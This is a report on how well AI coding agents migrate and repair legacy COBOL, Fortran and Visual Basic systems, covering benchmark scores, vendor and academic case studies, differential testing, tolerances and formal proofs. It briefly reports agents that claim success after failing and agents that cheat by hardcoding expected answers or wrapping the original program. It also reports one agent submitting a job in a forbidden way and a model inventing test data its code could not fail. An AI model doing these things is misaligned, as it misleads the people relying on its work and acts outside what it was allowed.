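Agents succeeded at bug fixes about twice as often as at new features, and at new features about twice as often as at migrations. A bug fix leaves most of the program in place, and in most languages the agent can learn the expected format and rules from the working parts. A new feature has no such model to copy, and a migration requires the agent to rewrite everything.

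Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a migration depends on the language the agent writes, not the one it reads. Their evidence is that agents moved Fortran programs to C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran. But the benchmark's COBOL results don't fit this rule, because agents rarely managed to move COBOL programs to Java, Rust or C++, three languages that they write well. Something about the COBOL programs, perhaps their file formats and decimal arithmetic, must also matter. The write-up is also inconsistent in describing COBOL performance as near zero, although GPT-5.3-Codex solved over a third of the COBOL tasks.

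Legacy-Bench handles formats more realistically than most benchmarks, but it is less realistic about the environment an old system runs in. It runs COBOL with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler for ordinary computers. It only approximates features such as overnight job submission and transaction processing that are specific to mainframes, the large computers on which companies run most business COBOL. It omits some old languages, including RPG, PL/I and MUMPS. It also gives each agent one attempt.

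The tasks also come with clearer requirements than most legacy systems have. Tchourakov and colleagues write that the business rules in such systems are often recorded only in the code. In one of their tasks, the agent has to calculate what railways owe one another for borrowed freight cars. It must repair four program modules and write a fifth, following an industry circular that defines who is responsible for a car at each hour of the day. The work is demanding, but the agent has a published rule to follow, while the owner of a real system may have only the four faulty modules.

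The scores in Factory's *Legacy Bench* date from April 2026, and its leaderboard has no results for later models, so the scores show what agents could do that spring.

### Moving programs with the old version as the oracle

Migration has an advantage over repair because the team doesn't need to know why the old code behaves as it does, such as why a late-fee routine exempts accounts starting with 9. If the old program still runs, differential testing can use its output as the expected result for every input the team has.

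The least drastic migration moves code to a newer version of the same language. Amazon's MigrationBench tests whether AI tools can update projects written for Java 8, released in 2014, to work on Java 17. The top entry in Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* succeeded on 160 of 300 selected projects (53.33%) by the stricter of two measures. That entry used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and needed an average of 52.5 model calls per project.

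*Code Migration*, a harder benchmark from the model evaluation company Vals AI, tests whether an agent can rebuild a whole program in another language. In one part, the agent translates 30 open-source command-line programs, which take typed instructions and print text. Each is written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++ and must be translated into the other four languages, for 120 tasks in total. In the other part, the agent translates ten COBOL systems into Java. Some are open-source programs, and Vals AI built others to resemble working business systems, with overnight jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

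The agent works offline with the source code and instructions, then submits a program that the grader builds and tests. Each command-line task has roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests of the program's behaviour. A separate checker gives a score of zero to any submission that cheats, for example by writing expected answers into the code or by using a thin wrapper that calls the original program and would therefore pass every test.

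The main score is the average share of hidden tests passed. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first of 79 models with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. The target language made little difference. Averaged over all models, scores on the command-line programs ranged from 21.90% for Rust to 23.13% for Java.

A high average does not mean that most of the translated programs are usable. GPT-6 Astra averaged 67.5%, passing at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line tasks and at least 65% on 78, but it did not pass every test on any task. Claude Fable 5 averaged 60.1% but passed every test on six tasks, and Vals AI names it as the only model to do so on any. That comparison does not mention the top two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it may predate them, and they may also have some full passes.

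Even good translations rarely pass every test in a large suite. If each of 250 tests had an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance of passing all of them would be about 8% (0.99^250). For an even chance of a full pass, each test would need a 99.7% chance. Real failures tend to come in groups, because one mistake can break many tests, so full passes should be somewhat more common than this. Even so, a score of 67% is far below what a company would need to switch off the old program.

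### The COBOL systems in the same benchmark

The benchmark's published averages imply COBOL scores that the ranking doesn't show. Each of the 40 source programs counts equally, so the overall score is three quarters command-line score and one quarter COBOL score. The COBOL score is therefore four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5, or about 70%. The table gives the result for several models.

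| Model | Command-line programs | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.3% | 70% |
| GPT 5.5 | 36.9% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.8% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.2% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 60% |

About 25 of the 79 models score 70%, to within rounding, and none scores higher. These models probably reproduced seven of the ten systems completely and scored nothing on the other three. Many scores fall close to a multiple of ten, and models of such different strength are unlikely to have all passed exactly the same share of tests on every system.

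Those three may have been too hard, but a fault in the benchmark seems more likely. Hard tasks usually yield some partial credit, as the command-line tasks do, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 should pass at least a few tests on a system of average difficulty. A grader that can't build or run any submission would give every submission a zero.

Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which revises the tests and runs the models in different agent software. Vals AI reports version 1.1 scores of 86.88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.01% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.58% for GPT-6 Astra. The models are the same, so the gains of 13 to 17 points come entirely from changes to the benchmark. Repairing three COBOL systems could add at most 7.5 points, so the rest must come from other changes to the tests or from the new agent software. Because Vals AI changed both at once, it is impossible to say how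 much each contributed.

If the explanation is right, many models could already translate the benchmark's COBOL systems into Java without failing a test, even though almost none could do the same for a command-line tool. This has more to do with the systems than with COBOL. Kimi K3 passed almost none of the tests on the command-line programs, so the COBOL systems it reproduced must have been far easier, probably because they were smaller or had fewer options to get right.

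GPT-5.4 was tested on both the Vals AI benchmark and Factory's Legacy-Bench. Its calculated COBOL score at Vals AI is 68.5%, whereas Factory found that agents rarely moved COBOL to Java successfully. Both benchmarks start from COBOL, so the difference must come from the programs and the grading. Factory's tasks contained many packed decimals and mainframe character codes, and a program failed if it got one of these wrong.

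### OpenAI's tests

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* announced better performance in languages with less code and documentation for models to learn from. Miranda's *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models specifically to write and migrate code in such languages. Karpathy's remark about chess suggested this development.

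OpenAI built two tests to measure the results, and their percentages count different things.

MultiLangBench tests whether a model can build a database engine compatible with SQLite, a small, widely used database program, from scratch in each of 20 languages. The score is the average share of tests passed (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.4%, up from 26.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 10.9% to 72.1% in COBOL and from 21.4% to 83.5% in Fortran. In Visual Basic, the newer model reached almost 90%.

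These figures show that a model can now write long programs in COBOL, a language agents on Legacy-Bench handled badly half a year earlier. They show less about old systems, because SQLite is among the best-documented programs in the world and anyone can find the right answer to a query by running it in SQLite. A model was probably trained on many copies of the SQLite manual, whereas a particular insurance company's billing system has no published manual.

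The second test is closer to legacy work. A model has to move a COBOL application to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what it does. Hidden tests compare the outputs byte for byte, and OpenAI counts a migration as successful only if it passes all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of cases at a low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model works through a problem before it acts. At a higher effort it succeeded in 97.9%, which reduced the failure rate to about a sixth.

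A byte-for-byte comparison is a strict check of the inputs it covers. If the tests include a balance of 45.67, a translation that rounds the fee to 0.69 fails, as does one that prints the right fee but omits a space. The comparison can therefore catch the formatting errors that Factory found so common.

The percentage is harder to interpret without knowing how many programs the test included. If it is a simple proportion, 97.9% requires at least 47 graded migrations. But a model can attempt one program many times and in five languages, and OpenAI's heading for the test is "Migrating a COBOL codebase", in the singular. A high success rate over many attempts at a few programs would show that the model is reliable on those programs, but not how well it handles a wider range of systems. OpenAI also designed the test, after training its models for this type of work.

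### One model, four scores

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% and 86.6% in OpenAI's migration test. In version 1.0 of the Vals AI benchmark, it scored about 70% on the COBOL systems and 63.5% on the command-line programs. Depending on which score they see, readers could conclude that AI has nearly solved migration or that it still fails a third of the time.

OpenAI counts only full passes, which should give lower results than averaging test scores, yet its numbers are the highest. Much of the difference must therefore come from the programs being tested. All models failed on three of the COBOL systems. If those three were faulty, GPT-6.1 Sol reproduced all seven of the others, and the two COBOL results nearly agree. The command-line programs would then be the outlier, and they are harder for reasons that have little to do with the age of the language.

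The scoring method can also reverse a benchmark's ranking. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 ranks above GPT-6 Astra by full passes but below it by average test score. In the payroll task from Legacy-Bench, the agent's program passed 24 of 29 tests, which would earn 83% under averaging but earns zero under Factory's count. Factory's count is more useful to a company that needs a working payroll program. The average is more informative for comparing models, because it distinguishes a program with one mistake from a program that does not start.

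Program size matters, though no benchmark has isolated its effect. LegacyCodeBench checks explanations of 200 COBOL programs, sorted into four levels of complexity. Kalmantic reports that scores fell by 0% to 9% from the simplest level to the most complex. But none of the programs has more than 3,000 lines, and explaining a program is easier than rebuilding it.

Factory, Vals AI and OpenAI all hide their tests from the agent. This lowers the agent's score, since it can't use the tests to find its mistakes, but it also makes the score more reliable, since the agent can't write the expected answers into the code. In a migration, an agent that can run the old program can make its own tests by comparing outputs. Hidden tests therefore lower its score much less than in a repair task, where the old program is wrong exactly where it needs repair. Vals AI's rule against wrapping the original program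 suggests that agents had access to it in at least some tasks.

### How quickly the scores rose

The results for successive models on version 1.0 of the Vals AI benchmark are directly comparable, because every model faced the same tasks.

| Model family | Scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT (5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Sol, 6.1 Sol) | 35.0%, 45.2%, 52.9%, 57.2%, 65.1% |
| Claude Opus (4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5) | 43.9%, 47.3%, 57.5%, 66.7% |
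| Claude Sonnet (4.6, 5, 5.5) | 39.9%, 44.4%, 69.8% |

GPT-5.4 was among the best models on Legacy-Bench in April 2026. By the end of October, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 at Vals AI and cost less to run, at $6.51 a task compared with $7.76. Cheap models improved too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.6% at $0.94 a task, slightly higher than GPT 5.5, which cost $6.44 a task.

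The improvement came from the command-line programs, where the GPT models' scores rose from 23.8% to 63.5%. Their calculated COBOL score rose only from 68.5% to 70% because GPT-5.4 was already close to the apparent ceiling. Such a ceiling can hide progress, as unfair tests did on SWE-bench Verified.

Progress was much faster on MultiLangBench. The average score rose by 61 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 points on the Vals AI benchmark. This may be partly because MultiLangBench requires models to write the old languages, while the Vals AI benchmark only requires them to read COBOL and write modern languages. GPT-5.6 Sol was so weak in the old languages that specific training could help a great deal.

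Current agents would therefore probably score well above Legacy-Bench's best result of 42.5%. If newer models have improved as much at its COBOL tasks as at MultiLangBench, a rerun would give very different figures. The proportion of failures that agents mistake for successes is less likely to have changed, because an agent that doesn't notice a wrong deduction lacks information that better knowledge of COBOL wouldn't supply.

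### What a company has to supply itself

All of these scores depend on tests that somebody prepared. The hidden suites for Vals AI's 30 command-line programs contain 3,000 to 12,000 tests in total, if each program has one suite of the stated size. Command-line programs are easy to test because a tester can type a command and check the printed text. An old billing system may read a database, update thousands of accounts overnight and send files to a bank, and a test has to capture all of that.

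Even a suite of this size can miss rare rules. If the tests for the late-fee routine were 400 random billing records, a translation that left out the exemption would still pass two times out of three. Benchmark makers have often written or studied the program, so they can deliberately add an exempt account to the tests more easily than a company whose programmers have left.

A company also needs to know which of its translated programs are wrong. If a system has 200 programs and a model translates each correctly 97.9% of the time, as in OpenAI's test, about four translations would contain an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is 0.979^200, or 1.4%. At the lower reasoning effort, about 27 of the 200 would be wrong. With tests as good as OpenAI's, the company can find the wrong translations and try again, probably at little cost, but without them all 200 programs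 look finished.

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes how IBM evaluates the Java that its mainframe coding assistant produces. The paper finds no single definitive method for judging a translation, so IBM combines many partial ones. Simple checkers test whether the Java is valid. Others examine particular parts, such as whether database commands still do the same thing, and further checks compile and run the program. A language model can also judge the whole translation, but it needs expert knowledge of COBOL to do this well.

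These methods rule out some errors but do not replace a comparison of results. If a translated late-fee routine omits the exemption, it is still valid Java and runs without crashing, and a model acting as judge may miss the omission. To compare results, the company needs an old program that still runs and a record of an account whose number starts with 9.

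## Case reports of modernizing systems without tests

A company whose old program still runs can record what it does and test a replacement against the recordings. Most published accounts of AI modernization describe projects that used some version of this method. They also describe how much work it took to make good recordings and which errors the tests missed.

### Mistral's Fortran migration

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how the French AI company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. The program, which simulates an underground reservoir, had no test suite, and its only documentation was old PDF files and code comments.

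Mistral's example is a routine that calculates the density of gas in every cell of a grid. It takes a density from a table and corrects it for the difference between the cell's pressure and the pressure in the table:

density = table density + slope × (cell pressure − table pressure)

The Fortran routine reads and writes all of these values as global variables. The C++ function receives one pressure and returns one density, and the loop over the cells is now in the code that calls it. The lines of the two versions no longer correspond, so a programmer can't check the translation by reading them side by side.

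Before migrating any code, the team therefore built what it called a parity harness. Mistral wrote subroutines that export the Fortran program's state, and agents added them to the old code at chosen points. A test framework then loaded the saved state into the C++ program and compared the final results, along with critical intermediate values chosen by the operator's reservoir engineers. In one run the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, and the test for the C++ module required the same number.

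This is a characterization test, so it would also enforce any mistake in the Fortran formula. Comparing intermediate values makes errors easier to find, because a difference in density means the mistake is in that routine or something that ran before it, whereas a difference in only the final result could come from anywhere in the 40,000 lines.

Checking one density is still a weak test, as Mistral's own listings show. The Fortran listing uses the same table entry, chosen by another routine, for every cell. The C++ function looks up an entry for each cell's pressure. The two versions agree wherever the lookup finds that same entry and may differ elsewhere. Mistral probably simplified the listings for its readers, but code with a real difference of this kind could pass a test on one cell and fail a test on the whole grid.

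The team also used agents to document the old code. An ordinary parser worked out which routines call which, and more than a hundred agents wrote descriptions, starting with the routines that call no others and working up to their callers. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* identifies understanding the old code as the most expensive step of a modernization. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, replied that AI works alongside the existing tools for mapping dependencies and data flows rather than replacing them, much as Mistral's agents worked from the parser's map.

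Mistral needed three attempts at the migration itself. In the first, each agent translated one Fortran routine, with no human involvement, over a week. The C++ worked, but the COMMON blocks had become global structures and the GOTOs remained. Mistral compared the result to Fortran retyped in C++ syntax. A harness that compares only numbers accepts such code, and Regehr found that structure has no good automatic check.

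In the second attempt, four agents (a planner, a coder, a tester and a quality reviewer) worked together on each module. The code was much better, but the agents would hit a bug, try a few fixes and stall, with no human there to help. A failing comparison shows an agent that a module is wrong, but it doesn't always lead the agent to the cause.

In the third attempt, a person ran the coder, tester and reviewer agents one module at a time and stepped in when they got stuck, while the harness still checked the numbers.

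Mistral acknowledges that the 40,000 lines were part of a 300,000-line codebase, were self-contained, and could run. Many old systems are neither self-contained nor runnable, and a team that can't start the old program can't record its behavior.

### Recording real inputs and outputs

Recording inputs and outputs looks easy for the Fortran late-fee routine, which reads a balance and the first digit of an account code and writes a fee. A few extra lines can save those three numbers at every call during a normal billing run. One record might be a balance of 4,567 cents, a first digit of 1 and a fee of 68 cents. A million 12-byte records would take up 12 megabytes.

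In a larger program, the hard part is knowing what the inputs are. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) used the Claude Code agent with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to adapt CReSS, a Japanese weather model, to run on graphics processors (GPUs). CReSS dates from 1998 and has about 260,000 lines of Fortran. The code stayed in Fortran, with added instructions that tell the compiler which calculations to run in parallel on the GPU.

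The researchers ran the original model on a real typhoon from September 2022 and saved the inputs and outputs of 162 sections of code, which they called kernels. Invented inputs would not have been realistic enough, because the state of a simulated storm develops over many steps. Saving the state took more than 2,000 instructions, hundreds of which were valid only under certain settings. The researchers point out that even a 99% success rate would leave about 20 of them missing or wrong. Each new attempt required rerunning the simulation, which took about an hour.

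They found an easier way to catch omissions, using a compiler setting that makes it an error to use a variable in a parallel section without declaring how the section shares it. To help build another automatic check, the agent applied the setting to copies of the kernels and added each variable the compiler flagged to its list until the copies compiled.

The compiler could not catch some errors. When an option in CReSS is off, the program passes a tiny placeholder to routines that declare a full-sized array, then crashes when it tries to save the full array. In one run, the agent attributed the crash to the routine that saves the data and kept rewriting it until a researcher stopped the run. In other runs, it fixed one variable, ran the simulation for another hour, and then hit the same problem with the next variable.

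The researchers tested remedies on a smaller version of the task with 15 kernels. When the agent received its instructions only at the start, it finished in three of five runs, partly because it lost some of the rules when a new session took over. When the instructions stayed available as files, it finished in all five, but ran the simulation one to seven times per run. The researchers then added a rule that, after a crash, the agent must look for similar errors before trying again. Four runs finished with one to three simulations each, and the researchers stopped the fifth because the agent had submitted a job in a forbidden way. Five runs per method are too few for precise comparisons, but the results suggest that an agent doesn't limit its use of a computationally demanding check unless told to.

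### Running the old code in isolation

Once the state is on disk, each piece of old code can run by itself as a small program. Hoshino and colleagues first ran these isolated copies and required them to reproduce the saved outputs. Because there was no new version yet, a failure meant that the recording or the isolated copy was faulty. For the late fee, the team would run the old routine alone on 4,567 cents and a first digit of 1. If it returned anything other than 68, the routine must depend on something that nobody had recorded.

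Isolating a business program usually also requires substitutes for the mainframe around it. Sanders (2026), in *Mainframe modernization is a verification problem*, describes a product by his company, Mechanical Orchard, that translates COBOL into a version developers can run on their own machines, with stand-ins for mainframe services. The expected results then come from the translated program, so a mistake in the translation or a stand-in carries over into them. A team can limit this risk by saving some outputs from the real mainframe and checking that the simulated one reproduces them.

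Sometimes even the source code is hard to recover. *From Punch Cards to the AI Age* describes how Nils Tångefjord Basse revived a 1972 Fortran program that simulates flow in curved pipes. He used text-recognition software to digitize the code and AI tools to convert and debug it, and the modern version reproduces the original output. Old results can be used to check the new version if they still exist, although they cover only the cases someone ran at the time.

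### Setting tolerances

A new program may give slightly different numbers without being wrong. GPUs can add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, and their functions for exponentials and logarithms may differ in the last digits. Hoshino and colleagues therefore allowed a small relative error for every number in a kernel's output:

error = |new − old| / max(|old|, 10⁻²⁰), which must not exceed 10⁻⁵

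The 10⁻²⁰ prevents a division by zero.

Most kernels passed, but five exceeded the limit, each at a single point. In one, the program applies a correction when the temperature is at or below 233.16 kelvin. The old processor calculated 233.16002 and the GPU 233.16000, so only the GPU version applied the correction. In another, the old value was exactly zero and the new one was 0.000000019. The error formula divides this difference by 10⁻²⁰, which gives an error of almost two trillion even though the difference is too small to matter. The comparison located the five differences, but the model's developers had to judge whether they were acceptable, and decided that all five were for this typhoon.

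Unlike the weather model's output, a fee should have a tolerance of zero. If a team allowed a difference of one cent in late fees, the comparison would accept a version that rounds instead of truncating, since the two results never differ by more than a cent. The weather model's relative tolerance would accept the same mistake on every fee above 1,000.00. Some outputs, such as the time printed on a report, differ on every run, so the team has to list them and leave them out of the comparison, and anything it leaves out by mistake goes unchecked.

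### Comparing old and new on the same inputs

Sanders explains why the inputs must come from the old system. He gave a general-purpose model access to all of the source code and had it rewrite READACCT in Java. READACCT is a small COBOL job in a demonstration system that Amazon publishes. The Java compiled, ran and passed its tests, but the model had also invented the test data.

The COBOL job looks up records in a file by key, while the Java version reads the file as one continuous stream. Real account data would have crashed the Java version. The COBOL data uses the mainframe's own codes for characters and signed numbers, but the Java expects ordinary text. The original calls a date routine that accepts two kinds of input and handles errors, but the model's version accepts only one. When the old job fails, it stops with code 999, while the new one returns 12, so an operator who watches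 for 999 would miss the failure. In each case, the invented test data matched the model's assumptions, so none of the tests could fail.

Sanders chose the example to promote a competing product, and he admits that a better prompt would have fixed some of these errors. The errors are still plausible, because they resemble the format mistakes that Factory found in its COBOL tasks and come from the same weakness as tests written from faulty code. Sanders also objects to having one model extract the business rules and another write a program from them. If the first model leaves out the exemption for accounts starting with 9, the new program can follow every listed rule and still charge those accounts.

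### Planting faults to test the tests

A comparison, like a single test, needs to be tried on deliberately broken code. In a guide to how it runs large code migrations, Anthropic advises teams to build a "judge" to check the new version before they translate anything. Claude first sorts the existing tests into those that call the program from outside and those that depend on its internal functions, which won't exist in the new version. It rewrites the outside tests to run on both versions, and other agents check that the rewritten tests are no weaker. The team then runs the judge on the original code, which must pass, and on deliberately broken code, which must fail.

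For the late fee, the team could replace truncation with rounding in one copy of the old routine and delete the exemption for accounts starting with 9 in another. If the second copy passes the comparison, the recordings contain no such account that owes enough to be charged. The team can then fill the gap before the migration by running the old routine on one. Planting faults can reveal missing records this way, as long as someone plants a fault in the rule that the recordings don't cover.

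*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar procedure used by Anthropic's plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude analyses the old code, maps its dependencies and extracts its behaviour as testable rules, each with a reference to the lines it comes from. The user approves a plan before Claude writes any new code. The plugin then compares the old and new programs on identical inputs, with declared tolerances for decimal numbers, generates edge cases, and introduces deliberate defects to see whether the tests catch them.

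The plugin finishes with one of three verdicts. PROVEN means the checks succeeded, PARTLY PROVEN comes with a list of what is missing, and NOT PROVEN means nothing ran, some result differed or a test failed. Separating "nothing ran" from success is useful because the agents on Legacy-Bench nearly always reported success after failing. But "proven" is a strong word for agreement on a set of inputs, and a user might mistake it for a mathematical proof. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes the plugin's features but gives no figures on how often its verdicts are right.

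Anthropic's guide draws on two of the company's own projects, one of which had no ready-made tests. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and Krieger treated every difference as a bug. He ran the whole migration three times, improving the rules each time, and threw away the code from the first two runs. Claude then designed further tests and ran them on four consecutive nights. They caught small problems that, according to Anthropic, no list of scenarios would have predicted.

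In the other project, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust. Agents wrote a million lines in less than two weeks, for about $165,000 in model usage. Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. The new version passed all of them before the merge, but 19 regressions surfaced afterwards, and the team has fixed them all. Few legacy systems have a test suite as good as Bun's.

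### A COBOL compiler in three days

In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known writer on software design, describes a similar port he heard about at a gathering of software developers. One group had used AI to clone the GNU COBOL compiler in Rust, producing 70,000 lines in three days. That is about 23,000 lines a day, far more than a person can read carefully, so confidence in the clone has to come almost entirely from tests.

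Fowler says he does not know how good GNU COBOL's own tests are, but that a team with access to an existing implementation can build a test suite from it. This method suits compilers well, because a team can take any COBOL program it finds or generates, compile it with both the existing compiler and the new one, run both results and compare the outputs. For C compilers, Csmith can generate the test programs.

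The story is second-hand. The event's rules did not allow Fowler to name the group, and the event's host, Mechanical Orchard, sells legacy modernization. The story is good evidence that agents can produce such a program quickly, but it includes no count of how often the two compilers disagree.

### Running both systems before the switch

The last step is to run both systems on live data, with only the old system's results reaching customers. This tests inputs that nobody thought to record. If a company charges late fees on 50,000 accounts a month and 1 account in 1,000 is exempt, the first month would include about 50 exempt accounts, and a missing exemption would almost certainly show up. But the trial would not test a rule about 29 February until 2028. The new system must not send bills or payments during the trial, so the code that sends them remains untested.

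Hoshino and colleagues took a similar approach with a full weather model, building it so that they could switch each kernel, or small group of kernels, between the old and new versions. When the whole model gave a wrong result, they turned on subsets of the new kernels to find the faulty one. The model then ran for 360 time steps, and its highest and lowest pressure values differed from the developers' reference values by 0.001% and 0.0056%, within the limit of 0.01%. Comparing kernels separately was especially important because two values give little information about a grid of about 100 million points.

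A parallel run takes as long as the business calendar requires, however fast the agents are. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* similarly says that agents can finish a modernization in months but change management still sets the pace.

### A migration with no comparison during the work

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) is a case study from Brazil in which an agent could read the old code but had no results to compare its work with. The system, used to manage shopping malls for more than twenty years, was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 moved 12 features to C#, a modern language, one at a time and without human feedback.

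The agent had the old source code, written conventions and a template for the new project. Alves, who maintains the system, had already listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations by hand from the old code. Afterwards he checked which of them the new version reproduced, partly by running both versions and comparing what they stored. A second engineer judged the 160 rules separately and agreed with him on 149.

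| Complexity of the feature | Features | Database operations reproduced | Business rules reproduced | Both | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 100% | 83% | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 77% | 85% | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 51% | 42% | 47% | $10.23 |

The agent reproduced 70% of the 331 items in 59 minutes, at a cost of $50.29. Only 6 of the 100 failures were incorrect implementations. In the other 94, the agent left something out, such as an import procedure, a report, a notification, a database operation or a single rule. The most complex features were missing whole parts, and one had no procedure for approving meter readings.

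The agent could have read all of this code, but it concentrated on the central files and overlooked rules elsewhere. For example, the old brand management screen showed only records whose number was above zero. The agent dropped this condition, which was in the screen's code rather than the main brand code. The exemption for accounts starting with 9 would be easy to lose in the same way.

Comparing the new program with the old one while the agent worked would have exposed many of the omissions, as long as the test scenarios used the missing parts. The study did not try this. It also tested only one model, from early 2026, gave it a single attempt at each feature and included only two highly complex features, so the 47% is a rough figure. Alves and colleagues expect a process with human feedback to do better. Their most useful finding is that the agent left things out, because reviewers who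 read only the new code can't see what is missing.

### Behaviour that recordings miss

Recordings cover only the values that somebody chose to save. Alves and colleagues describe a purchase request that, depending on the settings, triggers an email to its approvers and then waits for their approval. The C# version saves the request and its items but sends no email. A test that compared only the stored requests could still pass. A team also has to record outgoing messages, files, print jobs and error codes, and test with stand-ins for the services and devices that receive them. But a stand-in bank that accepts every payment file doesn't show how the real bank would respond.

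Saved inputs and outputs also don't include timing, so a translated job can calculate every bill correctly and still finish too late for the morning post. Hoshino and colleagues measured speed separately because a GPU version could pass every numerical check and still waste time moving data between processors. Their final version was about five times as fast as the old one. Errors that appear only when two jobs update the same account at the same moment are even harder to catch, because replaying recorded calls one by one never reproduces that overlap.

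Rare inputs may not be in the records. In the weather model, the agent left out a branch of one kernel. That branch ran during the simulation but not in the last call, which was the one the researchers had saved. The kernel passed its test, and the error appeared only when they ran the whole model. Saving every step was impractical because a single step produced more than 400 gigabytes, and 360 steps would have needed about 144 terabytes. The typhoon simulation used only 162 of the model's 387 parallel sections. The researchers left the rest unported and describe the port as validated for one scenario.

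A team that can run the old program can try any input it thinks of, not only those in its records. Reading the code helps the team choose inputs, but some rules are not in the code. One rule in the shopping-mall system blocked the deletion of certain codes, and the program loads those codes from its database when it starts. If testers copied the program without its settings, both versions would lose such rules, and the comparison would find no difference.

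Recordings, like characterization tests, preserve bugs, including those that users rely on. Under Krieger's rule that every change in behaviour is a bug, an agent that notices a real error in the old program has to reproduce it. Somebody who knows the business can review the list of suspected errors, preferably after the switch, when each correction is a separate and visible change.

Recordings also don't show what the result should be when the company wants to change a behaviour. Fowler writes that his colleagues long looked down on moving an old system to a new platform with all of its features, because many of those features are no longer used (he cites a 2014 estimate of 50%). A developer at the gathering argued that AI has made porting so much cheaper that an exact port should now always come first, followed by improvements.

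If a team works in that order, it can still check the new program against the old one. Suppose the company ports the late-fee routine exactly and then decides to round instead of truncating. About half of all non-exempt fees should now be one cent higher in the new version, with no other differences. A difference of two cents, or any fee on an account starting with 9, would be an error. If the team had changed the language and the rounding at once, it would have had to decide whether each difference was intended.

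### Failures and missing reports

Detailed public accounts of abandoned AI modernizations seem to be rare. In *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*, Davison (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 70% of the mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will not produce the intended benefits, because companies overestimate what generative AI tools can do. A project can miss its intended benefits by running over budget even if the new system works. BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on modernization, describes a large organization whose AI-led modernization of thousands of applications had disappointing results in its first year.

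The most informative failures appear in reports of success, such as Mistral's first two attempts and the runs that Hoshino and colleagues had to stop. They show how agents fail, but not how often projects fail. Suppose 100 companies try to modernize a system with AI and 30 succeed. If half of the successful companies and one in twenty of the others publish a report, there will be 15 reports of success and three or four of failure. Counting the reports would suggest a success rate of about 80%, when the true rate is 30%.

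Mistral, Anthropic and Mechanical Orchard, which all sell tools or services for this work, wrote most of the reports. Academics had less to gain from good results, and the results in their two studies were less flattering. In the study of a shopping-mall system, 100 of 331 items were missing or wrong, and in the other study the port was limited to a single typhoon. However, the company that owns the shopping-mall system supported that study, and the engineer who maintains the system did the grading.

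Teams also tend to begin with the parts that are easiest to check. The developers of Ladybird, a web browser, decided to move some of its code to Rust with AI's help. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, quotes the project's founder, who started with parts of the JavaScript engine because they were relatively self-contained and had extensive tests. That is good engineering, but success on such parts is weak evidence that the same approach will work on the rest of a system. The same caution applies to the 40,000 of 300,000 lines that Mistral moved.

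None of these projects had a comparison group in which programmers did the same work without AI, so the reports can't show how much time the agents saved or whether they made more mistakes than the programmers would have. The number of errors found after the switch is also hard to compare between projects, because it depends on users noticing them. Bun has more than 10 million downloads a month, so its users were likely to run into the 19 regressions quickly. A billing system that wrongly charges 1 customer in 1,000 a fee of 68 cents may not receive any complaints.

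## Machine-checked proofs in place of tests

Recordings and parallel runs test only inputs that somebody saved or that happened to arrive. Formal verification aims to cover every input in a stated range. A specification in logic defines what the program must do, a proof shows that the code does it, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step.

### A specification and a proof for the late fee

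In words, accounts starting with 9 pay nothing, and other accounts pay 1.5% of the balance with fractions of a cent dropped. If *b* is the balance in whole cents, *d* the first digit of the account code and *f* the fee in cents, the same rule in logic is:

```
for every b and d:
    if d = 9, then f = 0
    if d ≠ 9, then 1000 × f ≤ 15 × b < 1000 × (f + 1)
```

The last line requires *f* to be the largest whole number of cents that does not exceed 1.5% of the balance. For a balance of 4,567 cents, 15 × *b* is 68,505, so the fee must be 68. A fee of 69 fails because 69 × 1,000 is more than 68,505.

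The proof for the Fortran routine is short. If *d* is 9, the routine sets the fee to 0 and jumps to the end. Otherwise it divides 15 × *b* by 1000 and drops the remainder. Both inequalities follow because the remainder lies between 0 and 999. The proof does not depend on a particular balance, so it holds for all of them.

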